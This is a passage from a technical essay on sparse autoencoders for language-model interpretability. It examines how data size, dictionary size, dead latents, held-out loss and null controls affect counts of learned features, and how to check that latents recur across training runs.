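Multiplying by $d$ gives the usual form, with $\lambda = \alpha d/m$. At a fixed $\alpha$, increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 102,400 latents makes the penalty on each unit of activity 100 times weaker. A weak penalty leaves useless latents alive and lowers the residual length at which storing an activation reduces the loss. The researchers tried many values of $\alpha$, so some large dictionaries may have had a suitable penalty, but dividing by $m$ made suitable values harder to find. Undertraining, perhaps together with a weak penalty, is the more likely reason for the lack of dead latents. Too little data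 is still a plausible reason why dictionaries of different sizes learned rather different directions.

### The size at which the loss stops improving

Another way to estimate the number of features is to enlarge the dictionary until the loss stops falling. On training data, the loss can keep falling until there is a latent for every activation. Suppose an SAE with 16,384 latents has an unexplained variance of 0.20 on 300,000 training activations. Adding 16,384 latents that each store one activation perfectly would lower it to about 0.189. A reader could mistake that drop for evidence of thousands of new features, but the held-out loss would stay at 0.20.

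Using the held-out loss removes this false gain, but the number of latents at which the loss stops improving still depends on the amount of data. In the repetition experiments of Koriagin and colleagues, the held-out loss stopped improving at 32,000 latents when the SAEs had only a million unique activations. With plentiful data, it was still improving at 128,000. All of these SAEs were fitted to the same layer of the same language model, so the number of features can't have changed.

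Even with unlimited data there may be no clear stopping point. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses a formula from Gao and colleagues for how the loss changes with dictionary size at a fixed L0:

$$L(m) = A\,m^{-a} + B.$$

The constant $B$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited dictionary, and $A m^{-a}$ is the part that more latents can remove. This part shrinks each time the number of latents doubles but never reaches zero, so the estimate depends on how small a gain the researcher chooses to ignore. Suppose $a = 0.2$ and the removable loss is 0.10 at 16,384 latents. A researcher who keeps doubling until the next gain would be less than 0.010 stops at 65,536 latents. With a cutoff of 0.005, the stopping point is about 2.1 million.

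The held-out loss can also fall without the SAE learning new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features that vary along a curve or surface, such as the days of the week, which may lie on a circle. Covering such a circle with more latents reduces the error on new data as well as on training data. The SAE may then reduce its loss more by adding latents to a common feature of this kind than by learning a rare one.

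In their model, the $i$-th commonest feature occurs with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is now a measure of how fast frequencies fall. The loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that $m$ latents discover grows only as

$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an SAE with ten times as many latents discovers about 5.4 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature behaved this way and each of the others needed a single latent. In that case, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

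It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. When SAEs were trained on artificial circles and spheres whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after only a few latents. If real features have that shape, the overcount would be small.

Feature counts may also be too low. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features approximately recovers the most common features, and that larger dictionaries add rarer ones. A dictionary whose loss has nearly stopped improving may therefore still lack many rare features, because each contributes very little to the loss.

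### The number of latents that ever fire

Counting live latents avoids choosing a cutoff for the loss, but it requires choosing which data to check and how much. Researchers usually check a recent stretch of training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) counts a latent as dead after a million tokens without firing, and finds none among 4,096. Wang and colleagues use the last 10 million tokens, during which at most 16 of their 65,536 latents did not fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial activations, instead counts the latents that never fire on its evaluation data.

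The length of the stretch matters a great deal for rare latents. The table gives the chance that a latent with a firing rate of one in a million fires at least once, if its firings are independent:

| Work | Activations checked | Chance of counting as live |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 768,000 | 54% |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | 1 million | 63% |
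| *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* | 5 million | 99% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 million | Over 99.99% |

If Wang and colleagues had instead counted live latents on their 262,144 validation tokens, this latent would have had only a 23% chance of being counted. A large difference between the live-latent counts on training and validation data can therefore come entirely from checking different amounts of data.

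Whether a given definition of a dead latent excludes memorised points depends on whether training repeats the data. With 240 training transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, a stretch of 10 million activations covers the whole training set about 42 times, so a latent that stores a single activation fires about 42 times and easily counts as live. In single-pass training, every activation in that stretch would be new, and the latent would probably look dead soon after storing its point.

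The number of live latents also depends on how long the SAE has trained, and it can rise or fall during training. In the weather study, the share of latents in use rose as training continued, helped by a loss term that revives dead latents. Under an L1 penalty without such a term, useless latents die over time, so an SAE stopped early may have too many live latents.

Artificial data can show how misleading the count of live latents is, because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* mixes 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and pairs each latent with the feature it matches best. It then measures how often the feature is present when the latent fires, and how often the latent fires when the feature is present. A live latent can score badly on both measures.

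### The number above a firing-rate threshold

Requiring a minimum firing rate excludes latents that fire too rarely to be useful. Bricken and colleagues found a group of uninterpretable latents, which they named the ultralow density cluster, that fired on around one activation in 10 million. In the same run, almost all the latents in a more active group, whose firing rates peaked near one activation in 100,000, were interpretable. The ultralow density latents were effectively dead, but a count of dead latents would not have included them because they still fired occasionally.

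The replication published with their paper shows even more clearly that counting live latents can overstate the number of useful ones. Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer language model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents belonged to an ultralow cluster, so the live count was more than double the number in the useful group. The Conjecture dictionaries also had no dead latents, so they may have contained a similar cluster.

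These latents seem to be a product of training rather than memorised points, and Bricken and colleagues noticed that longer training killed off more of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later proposed an explanation:

1. A latent fails to find a useful decoder direction early in training.
2. Whenever it fires, it adds to the penalty without reducing the error enough, so training lowers its encoder weights.
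3. Its weights on most neurons fall towards zero, leaving weight mainly on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset.
4. Because the SAE subtracts an offset from every activation, the input from these neurons is nearly constant. The remaining weights therefore act like an extra negative bias and keep the latent almost silent.

This account explains why the latents in the cluster have nearly the same encoder direction while their decoder directions look random. These latents respond to something common to all the data, so they should fire about as often on held-out activations as on training activations, and testing on held-out data won't remove them from the count. Held-out data can reveal latents fitted to accidents of the training sample, but a different check is needed to find latents that never learned anything useful.

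With limited data, a firing-rate threshold may not separate the two groups. Among a million activations, a latent at the more active peak fires about ten times, and one at the ultralow peak has only about a 10% chance of firing at all. If the ultralow latent fires once, its firing rate is the same as that of a latent that stores one activation. The two can still be distinguished by their weights, because a latent that stores an activation needs encoder and decoder directions that both point roughly along the stored residual, whereas an ultralow latent's encoder and decoder directions are nearly unrelated. When their clusters overlapped, Bricken and colleagues separated them using the latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors, along with its firing rate.

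A high threshold on firing frequency also removes real features, while a low one lets in unreliable latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens from different random starts. The latents that fired most often in one SAE tended to have matches in all the others, and the rarest tended to have none. But many latents without a match fired more often than the average latent matched in every SAE, so no threshold would have cleanly separated the matched latents from the unmatched ones.

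It is possible to avoid a threshold by weighting each latent by its activity. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity and define the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If 1,000 latents are equally active, $F$ is 1,000. If one of them accounts for half the activity and the other 999 share the rest equally, $F$ is only about 63. A latent that fires once in a million activations adds almost nothing to $F$, whether it represents a memorised point or a rare feature. $F$ therefore measures how widely a network spreads its activity rather than how many distinct features it has. $F$ also depends on the training loss. Bereska and colleagues found that it levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary under an adequate L1 penalty, but kept growing under a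 weak one.

### How a tiny gap can accompany a large miscount

The gap between training loss and held-out loss can be a poor warning that a count includes memorised points, because the loss is an average over activations, the count is a sum over latents, and there are usually far more activations than latents.

Take an SAE with 32,768 latents, a million training activations and an unexplained variance of 0.200 on held-out data. Suppose that 20% of the latents, or 6,554, each store one training activation perfectly and never fire on anything else. They remove the error on 0.66% of the training activations, which lowers the training figure to

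$$0.200 \times \left(1 - \frac{6{,}554}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) \approx 0.199.$$

The gap is about 0.0013. With only 30 held-out transcripts, the uncertainty in the held-out loss could easily be ten times larger. Yet counting all 32,768 latents as features overstates the number of features by at least 25%, because at most 26,214 of them are real.

More generally, if a share $q$ of the $m$ latents each store one of $N$ activations, and the unexplained variance is $U$, the gap is

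$$\text{gap} = U\,\frac{qm}{N}.$$

With the same $q$ and $U$, the gap would reach 0.02 only with as few as two activations per latent. In the example with 300,000 activations and 16,384 latents, it would be about 0.002. The formula assumes the stored activations are typical. Storing badly reconstructed activations reduces the training loss more, and if their squared errors were nine times the average, the gap in the million-activation example would rise from 0.0013 to about 0.012. A gap of that size might be detectable with a few hundred held-out documents.

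A large gap doesn't prove a large miscount either. Tilted latents for real features also widen the gap, so an SAE might have a gap of 0.03 and no false latents. A researcher has to check each latent on held-out data to find out how many belong in the count.

### Counting on unequal parts

A simple check is to count how many latents that fired in training never fire on the held-out part. This unfairly penalises rare features if the held-out part is smaller. Suppose a real latent fired 10 times in training and the held-out part is a tenth of the size. The latent should fire there once on average, and the chance that it never does is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. If the two parts were the same size, that chance would be $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

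The correction for size applies the same calculation to every latent. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of training and held-out activations, and let $n_i$ be the number of times latent $i$ fired in training. If every latent kept its training firing rate, the expected number of silent latents on the held-out part would be

$$\sum_i e^{-n_i N_H/N_S}.$$

The next table applies this to an invented SAE with 32,768 latents and a million training activations. The last two columns give the number of latents that should be silent if every latent matches a real feature and keeps its firing rate:

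| Firings in training | Latents | Silent on 100,000 held-out activations | Silent on 1 million held-out activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 20,000 | At most 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 199 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,214 | 814 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,554 | 5,930 | 2,411 |

Suppose that the 6,554 latents in the last row each store one activation, so all of them are silent on new data. On the smaller held-out part, about 7,570 latents are then silent in total. Removing them all from the count would discard about 1,000 latents that match real features. Comparing the number of silent latents in each row with the expected number avoids this mistake. The rows for 10 and 30 firings match the expected numbers, while the last row has 624 more silent latents than expected. This excess shows that many latents in the last row are false, but not which ones, because a real latent that fired once in training would also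 be silent on this held-out part 90% of the time. With a held-out part as large as the training part, the excess grows to more than 4,000.

Holding out half the data is rarely practical when data is scarce. An alternative is to draw a random sample of training documents as large as the held-out part and count the latents that fire in each. Latents for real features should fire about equally often in both. In the example, a sample of 100,000 training activations would contain about 655 of the 6,554 stored points, so about 655 more latents would fire in the training sample than in the held-out part. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 40 if firings were independent, so the comparison would clearly reveal a fault that is almost invisible in the loss. The training set is ten times as large as the sample, so multiplying the difference by ten gives the approximate total number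 of stored points.

Here too, counting transcripts is safer than counting individual firings. If a latent's ten training firings all came from two transcripts, a held-out set a tenth of the size should contain, on average, only 0.2 transcripts on which it fires. The chance that the latent never fires there is then about 82%, rather than the 37% expected if the ten firings were independent. Replacing $n_i$ in the formula with the number of training transcripts on which the latent fires makes this adjustment for every latent.

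Even when the training and held-out parts are the same size and their documents are independent, real latents tend to fire somewhat less often on held-out data, because an SAE is more likely to learn a rare feature that happens to be common in its training sample. Suppose many features each have an expected count of 10 in both parts, and the SAE learns only those that occur at least 12 times in training. The learned features then occur about 13.8 times on average in training but only 10 times on held-out data, a fall of 27% without any memorisation. A moderate fall in a rare latent's firing rate is therefore no reason to remove it from the count. But if a latent fired in ten or more separate training documents and never fires in an equally large held-out part, there is good reason to remove it.

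## What a good held-out loss leaves open

A latent that keeps firing on new documents hasn't memorised a training document, but it may still not match any feature. The held-out loss measures how closely an SAE can reconstruct new activations. Many dictionaries can do this about equally well, and some incorrect ones do it better than the true dictionary.

### More directions cover fresh noise better

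Take noise with no structure at all, whose $d$ coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Its squared length is about $s^2d$. Its component along any fixed direction of length 1 is also normal with standard deviation $s$, and the largest of $m$ such components is about $s\sqrt{2\ln m}$ if the directions are random. The best of $m$ random directions therefore captures a share

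$$\frac{2s^2\ln m}{s^2 d} = \frac{2\ln m}{d}$$

of the noise's squared length. In a layer with 512 dimensions, this is 3.2% with 4,096 directions and 4.3% with 65,536. (The approximation is slightly high. More exact averages are about 2.6% and 3.6%.) None of these directions depends on the noise in any particular sample, so the share is the same for training and held-out activations, and the gap between the two losses stays at zero.

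The effect is much larger when several latents are active at once. Let $S$ be the sum of the squares of the $k$ largest among $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the $k$ best-aligned latents each take a value proportional to their component of the noise, together they capture a share of about

$$\frac{S}{S+d}.$$

For $k=1$, $S$ is roughly $2\ln m$, nearly the same result as before. With 32 active latents in 512 dimensions, the share rises from 32% to 44% as the dictionary grows from 4,096 to 65,536 directions. If such noise makes up a tenth of the variance, the larger dictionary lowers the unexplained variance by between 0.001 and 0.012, depending on how many of the 32 latents aren't needed for real features. The held-out loss can therefore keep falling after every real feature has its own latent.

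The effect is smaller in wide layers. The language model that Koriagin and colleagues studied has 4,096-dimensional activations. At an L0 of 32, doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents would capture less than an additional 1% of structureless noise. Even if everything their SAEs left unexplained were such noise, the unexplained variance would fall by only about 0.003, but it actually fell by 0.02. Most of the improvement must have come from new features or from finer coverage of structure that the smaller dictionary had partly captured. Noise confined to a few hundred directions would behave more like the 512-dimensional case.

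### A wrong dictionary that beats the true one

Suppose every activation contains feature $f_1$ at strength 1, and half of them also contain $f_2$ at strength 1. The two feature directions are perpendicular. If the SAE can use only one latent per activation, a dictionary of the true directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ leaves a squared error of 1 on the activations that contain both features, or 0.5 on average. Replacing $f_2$ in the dictionary with $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reduces the error to zero on both training and held-out activations, although the new direction matches neither feature.

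Chidambaram and colleagues analyzed this trick for noisy data, assuming that each data point is a sum of at most $k$ of $p$ true directions, plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. A large enough dictionary can hold a close approximation to every combination of two true directions. It then needs about half as many active directions for the real signal and can use the rest to fit noise. They proved that such a dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one, by an amount proportional to $k\sigma^2$, while some of the true directions still have no close match in it.

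The theorem concerns the expected loss on unlimited data, with the best possible choice of active directions for each data point. So a larger held-out set wouldn't correct the wrong ranking, and making the features stronger relative to the noise might not either. But if feature strengths are bounded, the dictionary in the proof has a size proportional to $p^2d$, which is about 600 billion for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, before any constant factor. The theorem therefore shows that a good held-out loss can't guarantee the right dictionary, but it doesn't show that SAEs of ordinary size find this particular wrong one.

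As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose masking. They choose the active directions and their values using only some coordinates of a data point, then measure the error on the coordinates they hid:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|x_{\text{hidden}} - (Dz)_{\text{hidden}}\big\|_2^2, \qquad z \text{ computed from } x_{\text{visible}}.$$

A direction that happens to align with the noise in the visible coordinates has no tendency to align with the independent noise in the hidden ones, so using it adds error there instead of removing it. Under somewhat different assumptions, they proved that the true dictionary's masked loss approaches the lowest possible value as the signal grows stronger.

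The experiments used 1,000 data points in 100 dimensions, each combining five of 200 true directions with noise about as long as the signal. Dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 directions were trained for 500 passes, either in the ordinary way or with masking, which hid a new random tenth of the coordinates at each step. Masking recovered the true directions better than ordinary training, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. Ordinary training left every dictionary with more than 200 directions further from the true directions than it was at the start. When the noise was much weaker, both methods recovered the true directions almost perfectly.

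With only 1,000 data points, the experiments mix two kinds of overfitting. The largest dictionary had one direction per data point, so ordinary training could also have memorised the sample, and a held-out loss would detect that memorisation. The experiments used a greedy search to choose active directions, whereas an SAE's encoder would have to learn to work with missing coordinates.

Masking doesn't penalise every wrong direction either. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the visible coordinates would usually identify the combined direction, which would then predict the hidden coordinates exactly. Masking removes the benefit of fitting independent noise, but merging features that occur together still lowers the loss of an SAE with too few active latents.

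### Good reconstruction with almost no features recovered

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the typical number in each activation.

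When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of latents used for each activation, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK's success also suggests that the other three didn't fail for lack of data, assuming all four trained on the same amount.

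In a more realistic version, the features' probabilities ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

If a dictionary is unrelated to the true features, an activation is effectively structureless noise relative to it. The noise calculation then applies to the whole activation, and $S/(S+d)$ estimates the fraction that random directions can capture. With 3,200 directions, 20 of them active, and 100 dimensions, the estimate is 62%. The three failed SAEs captured 67%, only slightly more than a random dictionary would.

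Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while preventing parts of them from learning:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

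The frozen decoders allow a direct check of the formula. The next table compares its predictions with the explained variance of BatchTopK SAEs whose frozen directions were uniformly random:

| Activations | Dimensions | Latents | L0 | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
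| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 160 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The agreement is close, so an explained variance of 0.3 or 0.4 at these sizes does not require learned directions. Random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations reach 0.57 on layer 12 of Gemma.

Other common scores separate the versions less clearly. Probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12, with the best random start for each version, were:

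| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent fires. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

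The soft-frozen result is less damning than it looks, because the SAE may contain thousands of poorly aligned versions of real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is far below one in $10^{300}$. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The encoder can still learn exactly when that feature occurs. The SAE's high scores show that inaccurate directions can do well on these tests. When the required cosine was 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68.

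### Errors that more data removes

More activations may or may not help an SAE that has learned the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, varied the amount of data on a noiseless artificial problem with 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 features active at a time. They compared SAEs with classical dictionary learning, which has no encoder and instead alternates between solving for the feature values of each activation separately and updating the directions. They paired each learned feature with a true one and scored each method by the average correlation between their values.

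Classical dictionary learning improved from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000, then levelled off, so its early errors came from having too little data. TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. The same per-activation search scored nearly perfectly when it had the true dictionary, which shows that the task was solvable.

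Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with the per-activation search. This barely helped for ReLU and JumpReLU, so they conclude that the learned directions are the main problem. TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its main weakness was evidently its encoder, since its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones and the search scored about 0.87 with its dictionary.

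The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also had about 90% of their latents active at once, although only 10% of the features were active. This was probably because the weight on their sparsity penalty was only 0.0001. More data wouldn't correct a badly chosen penalty, so their plateau is weak evidence that SAEs in general can't improve with more data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that classical dictionary learning failed on larger problems. With 5,000 features, the cosines between learned and true directions were only about 0.2 to 0.35 for both approaches. But they kept the training set at 5,000 activations as they added features, so each feature occurred only about 10 times, compared with 500 times in the problem with 100 features. A shortage of data may well have caused this failure, and a larger training set with the same number of features would have tested that.

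The differences were small on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, a classifier averaged 95.8% accuracy using features from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% using features from a TopK SAE, and 95.6% using the raw activations.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with plenty of data and enough latents can still learn wrong directions if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of which were active at a time. The SAE learned every feature when its L0 was 11. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed several features.

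The mixing improves reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. As in the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, when too few latents are active to represent every feature present, a latent reduces the error by including part of another feature that often occurs with its own.

A smaller experiment confirmed that the loss itself favours mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution for five features, two of them active on average, and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and training added a component of it to the latents for those four. When they reversed the correlations, so that the feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the added components became negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry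 could similarly acquire a negative component of every subject that rarely appears alongside it.

These correlations come from the data source, not just the training sample, so the mixing lowers the held-out loss too. A second SAE trained from a different random start would probably learn similar mixtures, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 is still necessary, but if that L0 is too low, the comparison can favour the wrong dictionary.

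The held-out loss can't identify the right L0 either, because it nearly always improves when more latents are active. In 2,304 dimensions, with 32,768 random directions, raising L0 from 32 to 200 increases the predicted share of noise captured from 14% to 41%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest another measurement:

1. Train SAEs with a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, subtract the decoder's offset from a batch of $b$ activations and take the dot product of every activation with every decoder direction.
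3. Sort all the products from largest to smallest and record the one at position $nb$, where $n$ is about half the number of latents.
4. Plot the recorded value against L0 and look for the minimum, or for the bend just before the value rises steeply at low L0.

A latent for a single feature should be nearly perpendicular to most activations, because most don't contain the feature. A latent that mixes many features overlaps with far more activations, which raises the recorded value.

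Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used smaller values of $n$ for the artificial data, where the measurement was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the curve bent near an L0 of 200, where small groups of latents also best predicted known concepts. Many public SAEs, they point out, have an L0 below 100. They don't consider the measurement a perfect guide, and for one layer of Gemma the curve was almost flat over a long range above the bend. The best L0 may also differ between latents, so a single value can be too low for some and too high for others.

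### Tests for false positives

A researcher can also apply the whole procedure to data that lacks the features in question. If the results look as good as those from the real network, the real network's results aren't evidence for those features.

In 2022, a reader of the Conjecture report suggested testing the method on data with a dozen clusters. A fair version of this test would match the real activations in number, dimension and variance, and use the same training settings. A TopK SAE with $k=32$ would almost certainly find too many features. For each activation, one latent can represent the centre of its cluster, but the other 31 active latents can only fit variation within the cluster. Over many activations, this could keep thousands of latents alive. That result would show that the number of live latents depends on the settings. Passing the test would show only that the procedure doesn't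 invent features in an easy case.

**Shuffled activations.** Another control independently shuffles each coordinate's values across activations, separately within the training and held-out sets. Each coordinate keeps its distribution, but combinations of coordinates recur only by chance. Rotating the activations to their principal components before shuffling also preserves their covariance. If an SAE reconstructs the shuffled data as well as the real data, with the same number of latents and the same L0, its held-out loss provides no evidence of structure beyond what the shuffling preserved. If it reconstructs the shuffled data much worse, the real activations contain further structure, though the SAE may have divided that structure into the wrong directions.

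**Random networks.** A third control keeps the real text but removes what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models at the start of training, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

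They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks. Most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, which is only about 380 per latent for the largest model. However, a subset trained on a billion tokens gave similar results, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the similarity.

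The structure that the SAEs found in the random networks was real. A random network still gives a word a similar activation each time it appears, so a latent that fires on that word will also fire on it in new text. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. A good description score therefore shows that a latent responds to something recognisable in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it.

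The four kinds of control support different conclusions:

| Control | What an SAE can still find | Conclusion if it scores as well as the original |
|---|---|---|
| A dozen clusters | The cluster centres | The feature count reflects the settings |
| Shuffled coordinates | The distribution of each coordinate | The loss is no evidence for directions that combine coordinates |
| Random network | Words and other regularities in the input | The score is no evidence of learned computation |
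| Frozen random decoder | When a latent should fire | The score is no evidence that the directions are right |

A report that an SAE passed a null test is informative only if it describes the null data. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained SAEs with up to 64,000 latents for eight or ten passes over questions and answers about fictional authors. They report that 424 of 438 passed a null test, but they give only the passing threshold and don't explain how they constructed the null data, so readers can't tell which errors the test would have caught.

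### Replies in defence of SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues, who describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and not of SAEs as such, provide some of the best evidence in favour of SAEs. Their summary that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is too strong. In 30 comparisons for each score, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. On layer 12 of Gemma, training the directions raised explained variance from 0.57 to 0.85, which removed about two-thirds of the error that the best random dictionary left. The held-out loss is therefore informative when a researcher compares it with the loss of a random dictionary of the same size and L0. This comparison would also have shown that the SAEs in the artificial test had failed, because their 67% was barely above the predicted 62%.

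A defender of SAEs can also argue that the structure an SAE finds in a random network is real. Text is already sparse, because only a few of the possible words and subjects occur at any one point. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a random matrix gives another sparse sum with different directions. They also found that passing data through a small random network can make it look sparser. On this view, the SAE correctly describes a simple computation, and the mistake is to interpret its latents as evidence of learning.

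Some earlier comparisons did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores were clearly higher for a trained one-layer model than for a random one. Heap and colleagues discuss work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess is a harder test because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the input the way particular words are.

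Another defence is that groups of latents may represent features even when single latents don't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting a classifier use the five best latents for each concept. The best frozen versions scored only 3.0% to 7.9% lower, in relative terms, than the fully trained SAEs, a difference that Korznikov and colleagues consider too small to support this defence. Five latents may be too few for a proper test. But even if the defence is correct, it would rule out the main practical use of SAEs, which is to label, count and steer with individual latents.

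## Checking that latents recur in fresh data and new runs

A label for a latent is of little use if the latent disappears when someone trains the SAE again. The latent can disappear because the new SAE was trained on a different sample of activations or started from different random weights. Training a few extra SAEs and matching their latents can separate the two causes.

### Two halves and three random starts

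With 240 training transcripts, the test has four steps:

1. Split the transcripts at random into halves A and B, keeping each transcript whole.
2. Train two SAEs on half A from different random starts, and a third on half B from another start. Use the same settings and number of updates for all three.
3. Match the latents of the two half-A SAEs with each other, then match those of the first with those of the half-B SAE.
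4. Compare both results with what random directions would score.

The two SAEs from half A were trained on the same transcripts, so any disagreement between them comes from the randomness of training. The comparison across halves adds the effect of a different sample. If 60% of latents match within half A but only 35% match across the halves, the change of sample accounts for roughly 25 percentage points. A data-point latent can match within half A because both SAEs can store the same unusual activation, but it won't match across the halves unless half B contains something very similar.

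The SAE trained on half B needs its own random starting weights because two SAEs with the same starting weights match perfectly before training, and latents that training barely changes will still match afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, the number that fixes those weights. They suspect that this explains an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

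The formula for a latent's tilt predicts how closely two latents for the same real feature should agree. If noise has $\rho$ times the squared length of the feature and each latent averages $n$ independent activations, each has a squared cosine of $n/(n+\rho)$ with the true direction. The errors of latents from different halves are independent, so the cosine between the two latents is also about

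$$\frac{n}{n+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 6$, as in the earlier example, the cosine is 0.5 after 6 firings in each half, 0.7 after 14 and 0.9 after 54. Two SAEs trained on the same half average the same noise, so their latents can have a cosine near 1 even when both are badly tilted.

Splitting the data also makes the test underestimate the quality of latents from an SAE trained on all of it. A feature that fires 14 times in the full set fires about seven times in each half, so the latents learned from the two halves have a cosine of only 0.54 with each other. A latent trained on all 14 firings would have a cosine of 0.84 with the true direction. A rare feature may also occur too few times in one half to be learned. If learning a feature takes about ten occurrences, a feature with an expected count of ten in each half reaches that number in half B only 54% of the time. A failed match across halves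 is therefore a reason to examine a rare latent further, but not enough reason to discard it.

### Matching latents one to one

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 12,000 in another. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

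| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
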